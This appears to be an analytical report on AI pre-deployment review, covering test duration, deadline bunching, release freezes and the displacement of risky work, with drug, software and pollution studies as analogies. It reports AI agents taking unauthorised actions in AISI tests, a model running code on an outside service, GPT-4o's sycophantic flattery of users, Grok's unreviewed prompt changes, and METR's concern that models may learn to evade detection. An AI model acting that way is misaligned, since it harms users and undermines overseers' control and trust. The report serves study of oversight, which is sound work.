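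AISI is limited instead by the length of its tasks. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview succeeded at nearly all the longest tasks in its main set of hacking tests, but only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI would learn more about how the models do on those six tasks by repeating them, but not how they would cope with a week-long one.

What a model is allowed to do during a test may matter more than how long the test lasts. Four days of testing, from 25 to 28 July 2026, were enough for AISI to record 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs with agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 was already public by then. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* linked the risks to internet access, tools, login credentials and weakened safeguards. There had also been a hint before the public launch,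 when GPT-5.6 ran code on an outside service during an AISI test and set off a security alert.

Some faults appear only when ordinary people use a model, but developers can now look for some of these before release. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the final answer in each, and used software to label the results. It forecast that answers breaking its rules on sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. When OpenAI checked the method by having GPT-5.5 rewrite its own final answers, the simulated rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones. This method can replace some of the waiting that a gradual rollout requires, but it can't show how a person would react to the new answer, or whether behavior that seems harmless in one reply becomes harmful over weeks.

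METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6's bad behavior was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behavior. But METR also warns that if a later model behaved much better, ordinary tests before release could not establish whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. Testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out, however long the review lasted.

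### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. This is the best-documented case of a fault that passed a developer's checks, because OpenAI published two accounts of it. The fuller one is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of users' feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

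The new version then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Its scores on standard sets of questions generally looked good. A small group of users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to an old and a new version. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, were uneasy about its tone and said it "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks did not test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

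OpenAI therefore had to choose between acting on good scores and acting on a vague warning. It went with the scores and released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. It expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

Users soon found that ChatGPT praised almost any idea. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and raised concerns about mental health. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

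By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted OpenAI's written specification, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy. So OpenAI had a standard for this behaviour but no launch test to check that the model met it.

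Running the same A/B test for more days would probably not have helped. If 55% of users preferred the flattering version, OpenAI would have measured that preference to within about three percentage points with 1,000 comparisons. With 100,000, the margin would have been about 0.3 points, and OpenAI would have been even more confident in launching. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, so a longer test might have exposed the problem if it had followed the same users for several weeks and asked them whether the advice had served them well.

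The strongest argument for extra time is that the expert testers could have turned their sense that the model was "slightly off" into a measurement managers could act on. In another week, they could have written a few hundred prompts containing bad ideas and counted how often each version praised the ideas. But OpenAI first had to decide that the testers' unease justified a week's delay. Its managers overruled the warning, which the company later described as "the wrong call".

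OpenAI's changes to its procedure mostly fit that diagnosis. It said problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when the scores looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy and announce even subtle updates. The only change that clearly adds time is an extra trial phase, for some releases, in which volunteers use a model and report problems before launch.

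A fixed wait would have been a poor substitute for these changes, because outside testers looking for hacking or weapons skills would have had little reason to ask the model about a bad business plan. In this case, it would have been better to let any senior tester trigger a hold just long enough to test a suspicion.

Outside testers also need to be able to raise an alarm. METR tested GPT-5.6 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information. Another month of testing would not have removed that right.

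### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare how many faults longer and shorter tests of frontier models find. The next section uses such comparisons for drugs, but they are an imperfect guide because a model, unlike a drug's chemical formula, can change between testing and release.

Comparing past releases would be a misleading way to judge whether longer testing helps, because developers and governments are likely to spend longer testing the models that worry them most. Those models may well cause more problems after release, which would make it look as if longer testing made models more dangerous. Popular models also have more users to discover their faults.

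Assigning review periods at random would avoid this, but there are too few models. Suppose models tested for 14 days average four serious faults discovered after release, and models tested for 30 days average three. Researchers would need about 55 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At six releases every three months, that would take more than four years, by which time the models and the tests would be very different.

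A more practical study would follow each model over time. Testers would receive the final version, test it for 90 days even if the developer released it sooner, and record the date and severity of each fault. Researchers could count how many of the serious faults testers had found by day 14 and by day 30. They would also record faults that users reported first. They would track the testers' working hours and computing budget too, since a team that doubled in size on day 20 would make the later days look more productive.

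If two teams tested a model independently, a reviewer could roughly estimate how many faults both had missed. Suppose one team found 12 faults and the other 10, with six in common. The estimated total would be 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The teams would have found 16 different faults, leaving about four undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy faults, but it would give the reviewer a better reason to extend or end a test than the date alone.

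Much of this information may already exist. OpenAI repaired GPT-5.6's safeguards while its four private teams were still working, so it probably knows when they reported each fault. It could publish those dates and the severity of each fault without describing the attacks.

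## Whether fixed dates cause rushed work

Extra testing time helps only if people use it well, and a fixed date can change how they work. Reviewers may settle their unfinished cases in the last few days before a deadline. Developers may hurry changes out before a freeze starts, then release everything they held back as soon as it ends. Economists call this bunching. It does harm if the bunched work is worse than the rest, or if its faults are harder to trace. Most of the evidence comes from drug regulators and software companies, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

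### Ten changes released together

A developer has ten changes ready for the instructions and software behind a chatbot, and one of them makes the answers worse. If the developer releases one change a day and complaints start on the seventh day, the seventh change is the most likely cause. It might do harm only in combination with an earlier change, but then there are only six pairs to check. If the developer releases all ten on the day a freeze ends, the cause could be any of the ten changes or any of 45 pairs.

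The developer can find the faulty change by switching off half the changes, testing again and halving the list of suspects each time. With one faulty change among ten, this takes up to four rounds, or eight days if each round takes two days. Undoing all ten changes stops the harm sooner but removes nine good changes, one of which may be a security fix.

A large batch of changes is also more likely to contain several faults. If each change has a 5% chance of a serious fault, a batch of ten has a 40% chance of at least one and a 9% chance of two or more. When two faults cause similar complaints, removing one doesn't stop the complaints, and staff may wrongly conclude that the change they removed was not at fault.

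Releasing changes one at a time helps less with faults that take weeks to appear, because several more changes will have gone out by then. In a podcast from Meta (2026), engineers discuss using AI to narrow down which changes in a batch might have caused a problem. They also describe warning signals so noisy that people convince themselves nothing is wrong.

### Drug approvals in December

Drug regulators bunch their decisions even when no law requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined 3,312 approvals in the United States between 1980 and 2016, and 4,871 in the European Union, the UK, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014.

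December accounted for 15.1% of drug approvals in the United States and 21.1% in the other places combined, compared with about 8.3% if approvals were spread evenly across the months. American regulators also approved about 46% more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in either of the earlier ten-day periods, and regulators elsewhere approved about 51% more. Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

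These deadlines were informal. The agencies' official targets run from the date of each application, for example 300 days for an ordinary American review and 210 days for a European one, so they fall throughout the year. The American agency, the FDA, reports its output for a financial year that ends in September, so an annual quota would have produced a rush that month. Cohen and colleagues think regulators want to finish pending work before a break. They suggest that regulators hurry approvals but not rejections because the number of approvals is public at once, while any harm may take years to appear.

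Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. Drugs approved at the end of a month had a similar increase. The pattern also held for hospitalisations and deaths in the American data, which record how serious each case was. In the United States, each December drug had about 10% more reports when December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher.

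Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **More popular drugs.** A widely used drug attracts more reports even if it is safe. Adjusting for the size of the American market didn't remove the effect.
- **Harder cases.** Regulators might leave difficult drugs until the end of the year. But December drugs were no more novel than others, in their chemistry or in how they worked, and had not spent unusually long under review.
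- **Timing by companies.** A company hoping for a hurried December review would apply in February, or in June for a priority drug. The researchers found no sign that companies did this. Drugs that were due for a decision in December had no more adverse effects than others.

After these checks, hurried review is the most plausible explanation, but the study can't prove it because the data cover only approved drugs and the approval dates weren't randomly assigned. The estimate that hurried reviews caused 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the EU is much less certain. The lower figure comes from multiplying 77 December drugs by 1,200 reports each, then by the 20% increase and by the 7.6% of reports that involve a death. The researchers call their assumptions conservative, but this calculation attributes every additional reported death to haste. It also leaves out patients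 who benefited from getting a drug sooner, as the researchers acknowledge.

They propose two remedies. One would limit each month's approvals to twice the average of the previous 11 months. That limit would do little in the United States, where December had 15.1% of the year's approvals and the limit would have allowed about 15.4%. In the other places, it would have allowed December about 14.4%, well below the actual 21.1%.

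The other remedy is a second review of drugs approved just before the end of a month, the end of the year or a long holiday. These drugs would go into a "holding tank" for a final check soon afterwards, and companies could not sell them until they passed. This addresses hurried decisions directly, but it also delays good drugs. The agency would need enough staff for these checks, or the rush might move to January.

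### The FDA's official deadlines

A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency promised faster decisions. It aims to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

In March 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before FDA deadlines were more likely to prove dangerous. Of these drugs, 14% were later withdrawn or given a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, compared with 3% of other drugs. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reported that they included the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart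 attacks and strokes.

The FDA disputed the study. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready". Officials also said they could not reproduce the numbers, and one, Douglas Throckmorton, said the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

Carpenter published a correction that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 approved close to the deadline, 15% later had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's records had omitted some too.

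The corrected risk was about three times as high for late approvals, down from nearly five times in the original study. The percentages represent roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so misclassifying a few drugs can change the result substantially. Allowing for chance alone, the true difference could plausibly be between 2 and 18 percentage points. The two sides may also have defined "close to the deadline" differently, since only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's revised data fell into that group.

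The deadline is also hard to blame with confidence because difficult drugs take longer to review. More of them will be undecided as the deadline approaches, and they may be riskier however carefully anyone reviews them. The December study is less open to this objection because the rush it examined followed the calendar, not the age of each application.

Later research hasn't settled the matter. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Carpenter and others that again found more approvals just before the deadlines and more safety problems afterwards. They also cite two papers, from 2008 and 2017, that challenge the original findings. The evidence that approvals bunch near deadlines is much stronger than the evidence of harm, since even the FDA agreed that most approvals came at or near the deadline.

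### Faults by weekday and hour

Many programmers believe that nobody should release software on a Friday. *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, 2005) gives this belief some support. The study examined two large open-source projects, the programming tool Eclipse and the Mozilla web browser, and traced each repair back to the earlier change that had made it necessary. In Eclipse, 12.2% of Friday's changes later needed a repair, compared with 11.4% on average. In Mozilla, the figures were 46.2% and 41.5%. The differences are small, and the study did not test whether chance could explain them.

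*Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics*, a larger study by Eyolfson, Tan and Lam, did not replicate the Friday effect. It examined about 307,000 changes to the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), the database PostgreSQL and the display software Xorg. The buggiest changes were made on Mondays for Linux and Sundays for PostgreSQL, and no day stood out for Xorg. Bugginess varied more consistently with the hour of the change.

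| Project | Changes | Faulty overall | Faulty, midnight to 4 a.m. | Faulty, 8 a.m. to noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 263,780 | 25.6% | 29.4% | 22.6% |
| PostgreSQL | 32,499 | 24.3% | 26.5% | 19.8% |
| Xorg | 10,835 | 20.3% | 24.1% | 18.0% |

In Linux, PostgreSQL and Xorg, late-night changes were faulty six to seven percentage points more often than morning ones. Tiredness is an obvious explanation, but people may also do different work at night. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018) found that repairs made up a slightly larger share of work on the Firefox browser outside office hours. More repairs could mean more faults, because in Eclipse a repair was almost three times as likely as other changes to need a further repair. This probably doesn't explain the late-night faults in the first three projects, because their share of repairs hardly varied with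 the hour.

Eyolfson and colleagues identified faults by searching programmers' notes for the word "fix". This search found only 64% to 73% of the real repairs, and up to a quarter of the notes it picked out did not describe a repair. Who made a change mattered more than the hour they made it. Linux programmers with less than two years on the project made faulty changes about 30% of the time, compared with about 21% for more senior ones.

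When changes bunch up around a fixed date, their size may matter more than their timing. In Eclipse, changes that later needed repair touched 7.5 files on average, compared with 2.6 for other changes. The "stable" version of Linux accepts only tested changes that are under 100 lines and fix a single problem. About 20% of the changes chosen for it proved faulty, compared with 26% of the rest. So a deadline that leads programmers to combine small changes into one large one could do more harm than one that makes them work on a Friday.

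Fewer people are around at the weekend to notice a fault, which is still a good reason to avoid Friday releases. Firefox developers post about a quarter as many comments on a weekend day as on a weekday, according to *Abnormal Working Hours* (2017). OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users just before a weekend. The weekday studies give little reason to think that a model released on a Tuesday would have flattered users less, but more staff might have been at work when the complaints came in.

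### Meta's risk scores

Many companies use freezes, but there is little research on how well they work. The most detailed study comes from Meta. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company moved from blocking nearly all changes to blocking only the riskiest.

Meta freezes changes for two main reasons. During big events and holidays, an outage would affect unusually many people. Weekend freezes are mainly meant to spare engineers from emergency calls by putting off outages until Monday. At first, Meta blocked every change during its most sensitive periods unless an engineer obtained an exception. Engineers objected that this also stopped harmless work, such as changes to internal tools.

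Next, Meta asked experts to list the riskiest parts of its software. Applied to past records, this method would have held back 27.3% of changes, including 38% of those that caused outages. That is only somewhat better than holding back the same number at random, which would have caught about 27%. A statistical formula that scored each change would have caught 60.8% without holding back more changes than the experts' list. The formula relied mainly on whether a change touched a file involved in an earlier outage, whether it affected core services and how many lines it altered.

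Meta used a simpler version, which scored files, during three days of record traffic in July 2023. It flagged 26% of changes. Engineers could release a flagged change by giving an acceptable reason, and did so for 8.8% of all changes. They asked experts to approve another 1%, and the experts approved about a quarter of those. The remaining flagged changes, about 17% of all changes, waited until the three days were over, and there were no major outages.

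The main trial ran the following winter, from mid-November to January. The formula flagged 16% of changes, and about 10% had to wait. Meta's engineers released 42% more changes than in the previous winter's freeze, yet outages fell by 52%. Outages per change therefore fell by about two-thirds.

These results are impressive, but they compare only two winters at one company, Meta, where most of the researchers worked. The earlier winter may have been unusually bad, or Meta may have improved its testing in between. The study also gives no outage figures for the weeks after the freeze, when engineers would have released the changes they had held back, so it can't show whether the freeze prevented faults or only delayed them. It also doesn't measure how many changes engineers rushed out before the freeze.

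Meta has since expanded the system, and its score now uses a version of the company's language model Llama, fine-tuned to predict outages. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) reports that an earlier language model caught only 61% to 85% as many outage-causing changes as the simple formula. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that during one sensitive period in 2024, engineers released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked, with minimal effect on the company's services. Meta credits the scores with helping it eliminate major freezes.

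### Reviewers' deadlines for AI models

The drug studies are most relevant to the thirty-day American review, because drug regulators also have limited time to examine someone else's product. The studies suggest that officials would finish many reviews in the last few days before the deadline, and that the work would suffer most when several models arrived together. Counting thirty days from each model's submission spreads the deadlines through the year, but this may not prevent rushing, since drug regulators rushed in December even though their deadlines were also spread out.

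A rushed review of an AI model would be more likely to produce a thin report than a mistaken approval, because the American review can end without a decision. By contrast, a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. Officials reviewing AI models also have less reason than the FDA does to increase the number they clear by Christmas, because the government doesn't publish that number.

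The yearly review figures that De Mooy proposes could give officials such a reason. They could also help to reveal bunching if they included each review's end date, but outsiders would need many years of data. If officials finished 24 reviews a year, or two a month on average, four or more would end in December about one year in seven by chance alone. Cohen and colleagues could detect a December rush because they had thousands of approvals to compare.

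A monthly limit makes little sense for so few models, but a second check could work well. Officials could re-test any model whose review ended in the last three days of the period or in the week before a long holiday. They could re-test a hosted model in January, while people were already using it, but they would have to re-test an open-weight model before it was published.

### Developers' freezes on AI models

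Meta's experience applies best to the parts of an AI product that resemble ordinary software. The company found that changes to settings are another large cause of outages, and it has begun to score them for risk too. An AI developer could score changes to system prompts and serving software in the same way, and allow low-risk ones during a freeze. It would need a stricter rule on exceptions than Meta's, because an engineer who wants to release a risky change is a poor judge of whether the release is justified.

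Changes to the weights are much harder to score for risk. Meta could learn from a long record of changes and the outages they caused, whereas a developer may fine-tune its main model only a few dozen times a year. A model that has become too flattering also doesn't set off an alarm the way a crashed server does. Mockus and colleagues' approach works because a few files cause most of the trouble, and they warn that it would be useless if risk were spread evenly across the software. Fine-tuning can have side effects unrelated to its purpose, so no part of a model is obviously safe to ignore.

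Large batches also make faults in training harder to trace. If a developer adds ten sets of examples in one round of fine-tuning and the model gets worse, the developer can't simply switch off the faulty set. It has to retrain the model without some of the sets and repeat its tests. If each round takes four days, finding one faulty set could take 16 days. In the meantime, the developer can restore a hosted model's previous weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but users then lose the changes from all ten sets.

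The time of day may matter for a one-line prompt change, which a tired engineer can write and release at 2 a.m. It matters much less for retraining, which involves many people working for days or weeks.

A freeze on AI changes should therefore end gradually. If ten prompt and software changes are waiting on 5 January, the developer could release the most urgent fix that day and then one more change each day, finishing on 14 January. Changes to the weights would need longer gaps between them, because each one takes longer to test.

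A rush before the freeze is harder to prevent. Moving the last release date from 10 December to 3 December would make people hurry a week earlier. A more effective policy would be to require the usual tests in full for every change, however close the freeze is, and to make unfinished changes wait until January. Managers would also have to stop treating the start of the freeze as a target.

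## Whether risky work moves to unwatched times and places

Displacement is the movement of restricted activity to times, places or models that a rule does not cover. When a freeze ends in a rush of postponed changes, for example, part of the risk has only been delayed by a few weeks. An engineer might also change a model at night, a developer's staff might use a model before its public release, or a company might launch a model just before a law takes effect. The best evidence on displacement comes from pollution monitoring, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

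### The displaced share

A simple ratio shows how much of a rule's apparent success is real:

displaced share = rise in risky activity outside the rule's reach ÷ fall in risky activity inside it

Suppose a freeze prevents ten risky changes while it is in force, and engineers make seven more risky changes than usual after it ends. The displaced share is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7, and the freeze has prevented three changes overall. The share is zero if none of the activity moved, one if all of it did, and above one if the freeze increased the total number of risky changes.

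The ratio treats all changes as equally harmful. If engineers rush the seven later changes and each change does 1.5 times the usual harm, together they do as much harm as 10.5 ordinary changes, so the freeze has made matters slightly worse. With a share of 0.7, a rule does no good once the displaced activity is about 1.4 times as harmful as the activity it replaced.

Judging whether there were "more than usual" also requires a baseline, which in this example is the number of risky changes in an ordinary January. That number may be hard to get, because people tend to keep better records of the activity a rule covers than of other activity.

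Displacement is easy to confuse with temporary good behaviour. A factory that expects an inspector on Tuesday might postpone its dirtiest work until Wednesday, which is displacement. Or it might run its filters properly on Tuesday and go back to normal on Wednesday, so the pollution it avoided is not emitted at another time or place. The table compares the two for a factory that normally emits 100 units a day and faces an inspection every sixth day.

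| What the factory does | Inspected day | Each of the other five days | Average that inspectors record | True average | Displaced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves well only while watched | 98 | 100 | 98 | 99.7 | 0 |
| Postpones work to the other days | 98 | 100.4 | 98 | 100 | 1 |

Inspectors would record 98 in both cases. If the factory is behaving well while watched, each extra inspection cuts pollution a little more. If it is postponing work, extra inspections don't reduce pollution until too few unwatched days remain to fit the work.

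### Air quality on monitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in outdoor air, and a county that exceeds the limits faces expensive restrictions. Staff measure the particles by collecting filters and analysing them in a laboratory. The EPA has estimated the yearly cost at about $21,000 for a site that samples every sixth day and $41,000 for one that samples daily. It therefore lets many sites measure only one day in six, and publishes the calendar before each year begins.

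*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to measure pollution on the other five days. The satellite passes over each area at about 10:30 every morning and measures how much sunlight the particles in the air block. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, and found 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, which is about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

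The gap was larger when a county had more to lose. It exceeded 7% when the county's average pollution in the previous month had been above the annual legal standard, and it disappeared when recent air quality had been good.

Several checks suggest that the monitoring schedule caused the gap. Zou found no gap around sites that measured pollution daily, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When the EPA's network lost a six-day monitor, the gap in that area closed, although the satellite kept passing over.

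Local governments seem to have played a part, since they bear some of the cost when a county breaks the limit. Cities were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy on monitored days. The schedule influenced only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings, so warnings can't explain the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many makers of wood products, whose plants run at roughly 60% of capacity and can easily move work by a day. Moving work would be very costly for coal power stations, which often run around the clock.

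Zou attributes the gap to pollution being reduced on monitored days, not moved to other days. After 490 monitors that sampled every sixth day were retired, pollution rose on the days they would have sampled and hardly changed on the others. On this reading, the share of pollution that moved to unmonitored days was close to zero.

That conclusion is better supported for some kinds of shifting than for others. If polluters had postponed their work by a day, pollution would have peaked the day after each measurement, and it did not. But if they had spread the same work over all five unmonitored days, each day's pollution would have risen by only about 0.3%, which would be hard to detect. Even the overall increase of 0.87% that followed the retirements was not statistically significant.

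### Shutdowns, darkness and rain

Local governments can also stop measuring when they expect bad air. States run most of the monitors used to judge their own compliance. They can typically miss up to 25% of a monitor's scheduled readings each quarter, and the EPA ignores the missing days.

In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge for five days, in what was later found to be an act of political revenge. Around the time of the traffic jams, a nearby monitor in Jersey City stopped working for 13 days, its longest gap in the decade since its installation. An EPA investigation blamed faulty equipment. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) found that the monitor normally produced 88% of its scheduled readings between 2007 and 2014, but that this share dropped by 28 percentage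 points on days when the city had issued a pollution alert. This pattern makes the fault look less like chance, though the paper did not establish why the monitor failed that month.

The researchers then tested 1,359 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. A monitor was much more likely to show the pattern if its county was already breaking the limits. Federal officials suggested that agencies may simply be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a spell of high pollution, which would have the same effect on the records. Mu and colleagues estimate that the suspicious monitors would have recorded levels above the annual standard for fine particles on 23% of the missing days.

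Darkness can have a similar effect. The Dutch coast guard uses radar on aircraft to look for oil slicks. At night the crew can't confirm by eye that a slick is oil, so a ship's lawyers can contest the evidence. Vollaard (2017), in *Temporal displacement of environmental crime*, found that between 1992 and 2011, illegal discharges in the Dutch part of the North Sea rose suddenly after sunset. Since sunset comes hours later in summer than in winter, the study could separate the effect of darkness from ships' daily routines. An earlier version, *Temporal Displacement of Environmental Crime* (2015), notes that total discharges had already fallen considerably, so the displacement was fairly small in absolute terms. If surveillance caused that fall, the displaced share was low.

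Agarwal, Han and colleagues (2023) found in *Disguised Pollution* that sulphur dioxide readings in parts of China with many factories rose by 10.8% four hours after sunset. Their comparison allowed for the usual differences between hours of the day in each city. Government inspections may reduce the night-time pollution, but only temporarily.

Where monitoring happens can matter as well as when. A separate working paper, also called *Disguised Pollution*, finds that American power stations emit slightly more when the wind keeps their pollution away from the nearest monitor. The effect is clear only where the plant and the monitor are in the same state, and therefore under the same local enforcement.

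The clearest case of displacement comes from Chinese rivers, where stations measure water quality continuously. High pollution readings set off an alarm and bring inspectors. Rain dilutes the waste, so a factory can release more on a wet day without triggering the alarm. Zhao and Yuan (2026), in *Pollution in the Rain*, compared daily readings from 147 stations between 2014 and 2019. After heavy rain, pollution fell at stations with few factories upstream and rose at stations with many. Zhao and Yuan found that factories were storing untreated waste in tanks during dry weather and releasing it when it rained, rather than producing more on wet days.

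Zhao and Yuan estimate that factories release about 75,000 tons of the pollutant in the rain each year, enough to cancel 43% of the reduction in the government's five-year target. Because that percentage is measured against a target rather than a measured fall, it is only loosely comparable to a displaced share of 0.43. The result is still much worse than the pattern Zou found, because this pollution did turn up somewhere else.

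### Four routes for AI developers

The pollution studies suggest that displacement is most likely where people can move an activity easily and have a strong reason to. In AI, an engineer can move a system prompt change by a few hours, and a company can often move a launch by a week. Moving a pre-training run is much harder because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The table gives the figures needed to calculate the displaced share for four possible routes.

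| Route | Rise to measure | Fall to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made out of hours | Extra risky changes at night and weekends | Fewer risky changes during supervised hours |
| Internal deployment during a release delay | Extra harm from use by the developer's staff | Less harm from use by the public |
| Uncovered or open-weight models | Extra harm from models outside the rule | Less harm from models inside it |
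| Launches before a legal date | Extra launches just before the date | Missing launches just after it |

### Changes made at night

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time one day in May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about other subjects. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI admitted that someone had got round its process for reviewing prompt changes. The company promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok 24 hours a day and respond to bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

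Grok's unwanted replies stopped within a few hours, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Users of the social network X noticed the problem before the company announced it. They had also been the first to notice an incident in February, when an engineer told Grok to censor posts accusing Musk of spreading misinformation, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

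The May incident exposed a gap in monitoring, which xAI more or less conceded by promising a round-the-clock team. The review process was supposed to apply at every hour, so nobody gained permission by waiting until night, and the incident isn't evidence that a rule displaced risky work. The person may have chosen 3:15 a.m. because few colleagues were at work, but xAI gave no motive in its statement.

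A developer could test for displacement by comparing its own records from before and after a rule takes effect. A single incident at night wouldn't show how much risky work had moved. Suppose the developer starts requiring a second engineer to approve prompt changes between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Risky changes during those hours fall from 40 a month to 25, while risky changes at other times rise from five to 11. Six of the 15 changes, or 40%, have been displaced, and the rule still prevents the other nine each month.

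Grok failed again less than eight weeks after the promise of constant monitoring. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July led it to post Nazi references. The faulty code was active for 16 hours, according to Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*. The monitoring team may not have been ready, may have missed the problem or may have lacked the power to reverse the update. Constant monitoring is of limited use if night staff can't restore the previous version themselves.

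### Internal deployment during a release delay

If a rule delays only public release, the developer's staff can still use the model during the delay. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before its announcement, and an internal research model was the main driver of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. These cases show that internal deployment can be risky, but not that a release rule increased the risk. A rule would do that only if the delay made staff use the model more, or for longer, than they otherwise would have.

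Delaying a model's release is quite likely to lengthen its internal use. A developer that can't yet sell a model can still use it to write software and help train the next one, and the delay may free computing power that would have served customers. Suppose a thirty-day wait prevents ten serious incidents among the public, but the longer period of staff use causes two more inside the company, making the displaced share 0.2. Agents inside a developer may have weaker filters and access to valuable systems, including the weights. If each internal incident did five times as much harm as a public one, the wait would not reduce total harm.

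The delay to GPT-5.6 in June 2026 could help measure whether release restrictions move risky work inside AI companies. Altman told OpenAI's employees that the limited launch was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI could check whether its staff used GPT-5.6 more, and for riskier tasks, in the 12 days before clearance than in the previous two weeks. A rise in both would suggest that the delay had moved some risk into the company.

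The secret American framework may already restrict internal deployment. Axios wrote in its original report, on the day of the White House briefing, that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the thirty-day review. The models would also have to stay in high-security environments. Fortune took "employees" to mean the company's own staff, and noted that many earlier proposals had overlooked internal deployment.

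That is the most natural reading, but the sentence doesn't specify whose employees the limit would cover or how strict it would be. Axios had reported the day before that the framework was supposed to set rules on cybersecurity and insider risk for the period when the government has access. The limit may therefore be meant mainly to stop leaks of the copy under review, in which case engineers might still use another copy for their ordinary work.

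The effect of even a strict limit would depend on when the review began. If a thirty-day review had covered the last 30 of the 42 days that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, they would have had only 12 days of unrestricted use. All 42 days would have been unrestricted if Anthropic had submitted the model after them. The officials' request for near-final models makes the second sequence more likely. The framework is also voluntary, so a developer that needed its new model for research could postpone the review or skip it.

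Limiting staff use also has a drawback, because the developer's engineers are best able to repair the faults that testers find, and they can't do so without using the model. A workable limit would let them run safety tests and train better safeguards, but not use the model to write the company's software or build a successor.

### Uncovered and open-weight models

The American framework reportedly exempts open models, and according to Axios, many companies with less advanced systems would probably also fall outside it. Developers could avoid the framework by publishing a model's weights or keeping the model just below the threshold, while customers and criminals could switch to models that nobody has reviewed.

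Fortune reported that the exemption might help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. But some in the industry fear that customers will leave open models for closed ones that seem to have government approval. If that happened, activity outside the rule would fall and the displaced share would be negative.

New open-weight releases alone are poor evidence of displacement. Moonshot and DeepSeek were publishing weights long before the framework existed, and Moonshot published the weights for Kimi K3 a week before the White House briefing. Better evidence would be a company dropping plans for a closed model and publishing the weights instead, or a cluster of new models just under a known threshold. Outsiders can't look for such a cluster in the United States because the coverage threshold is secret.

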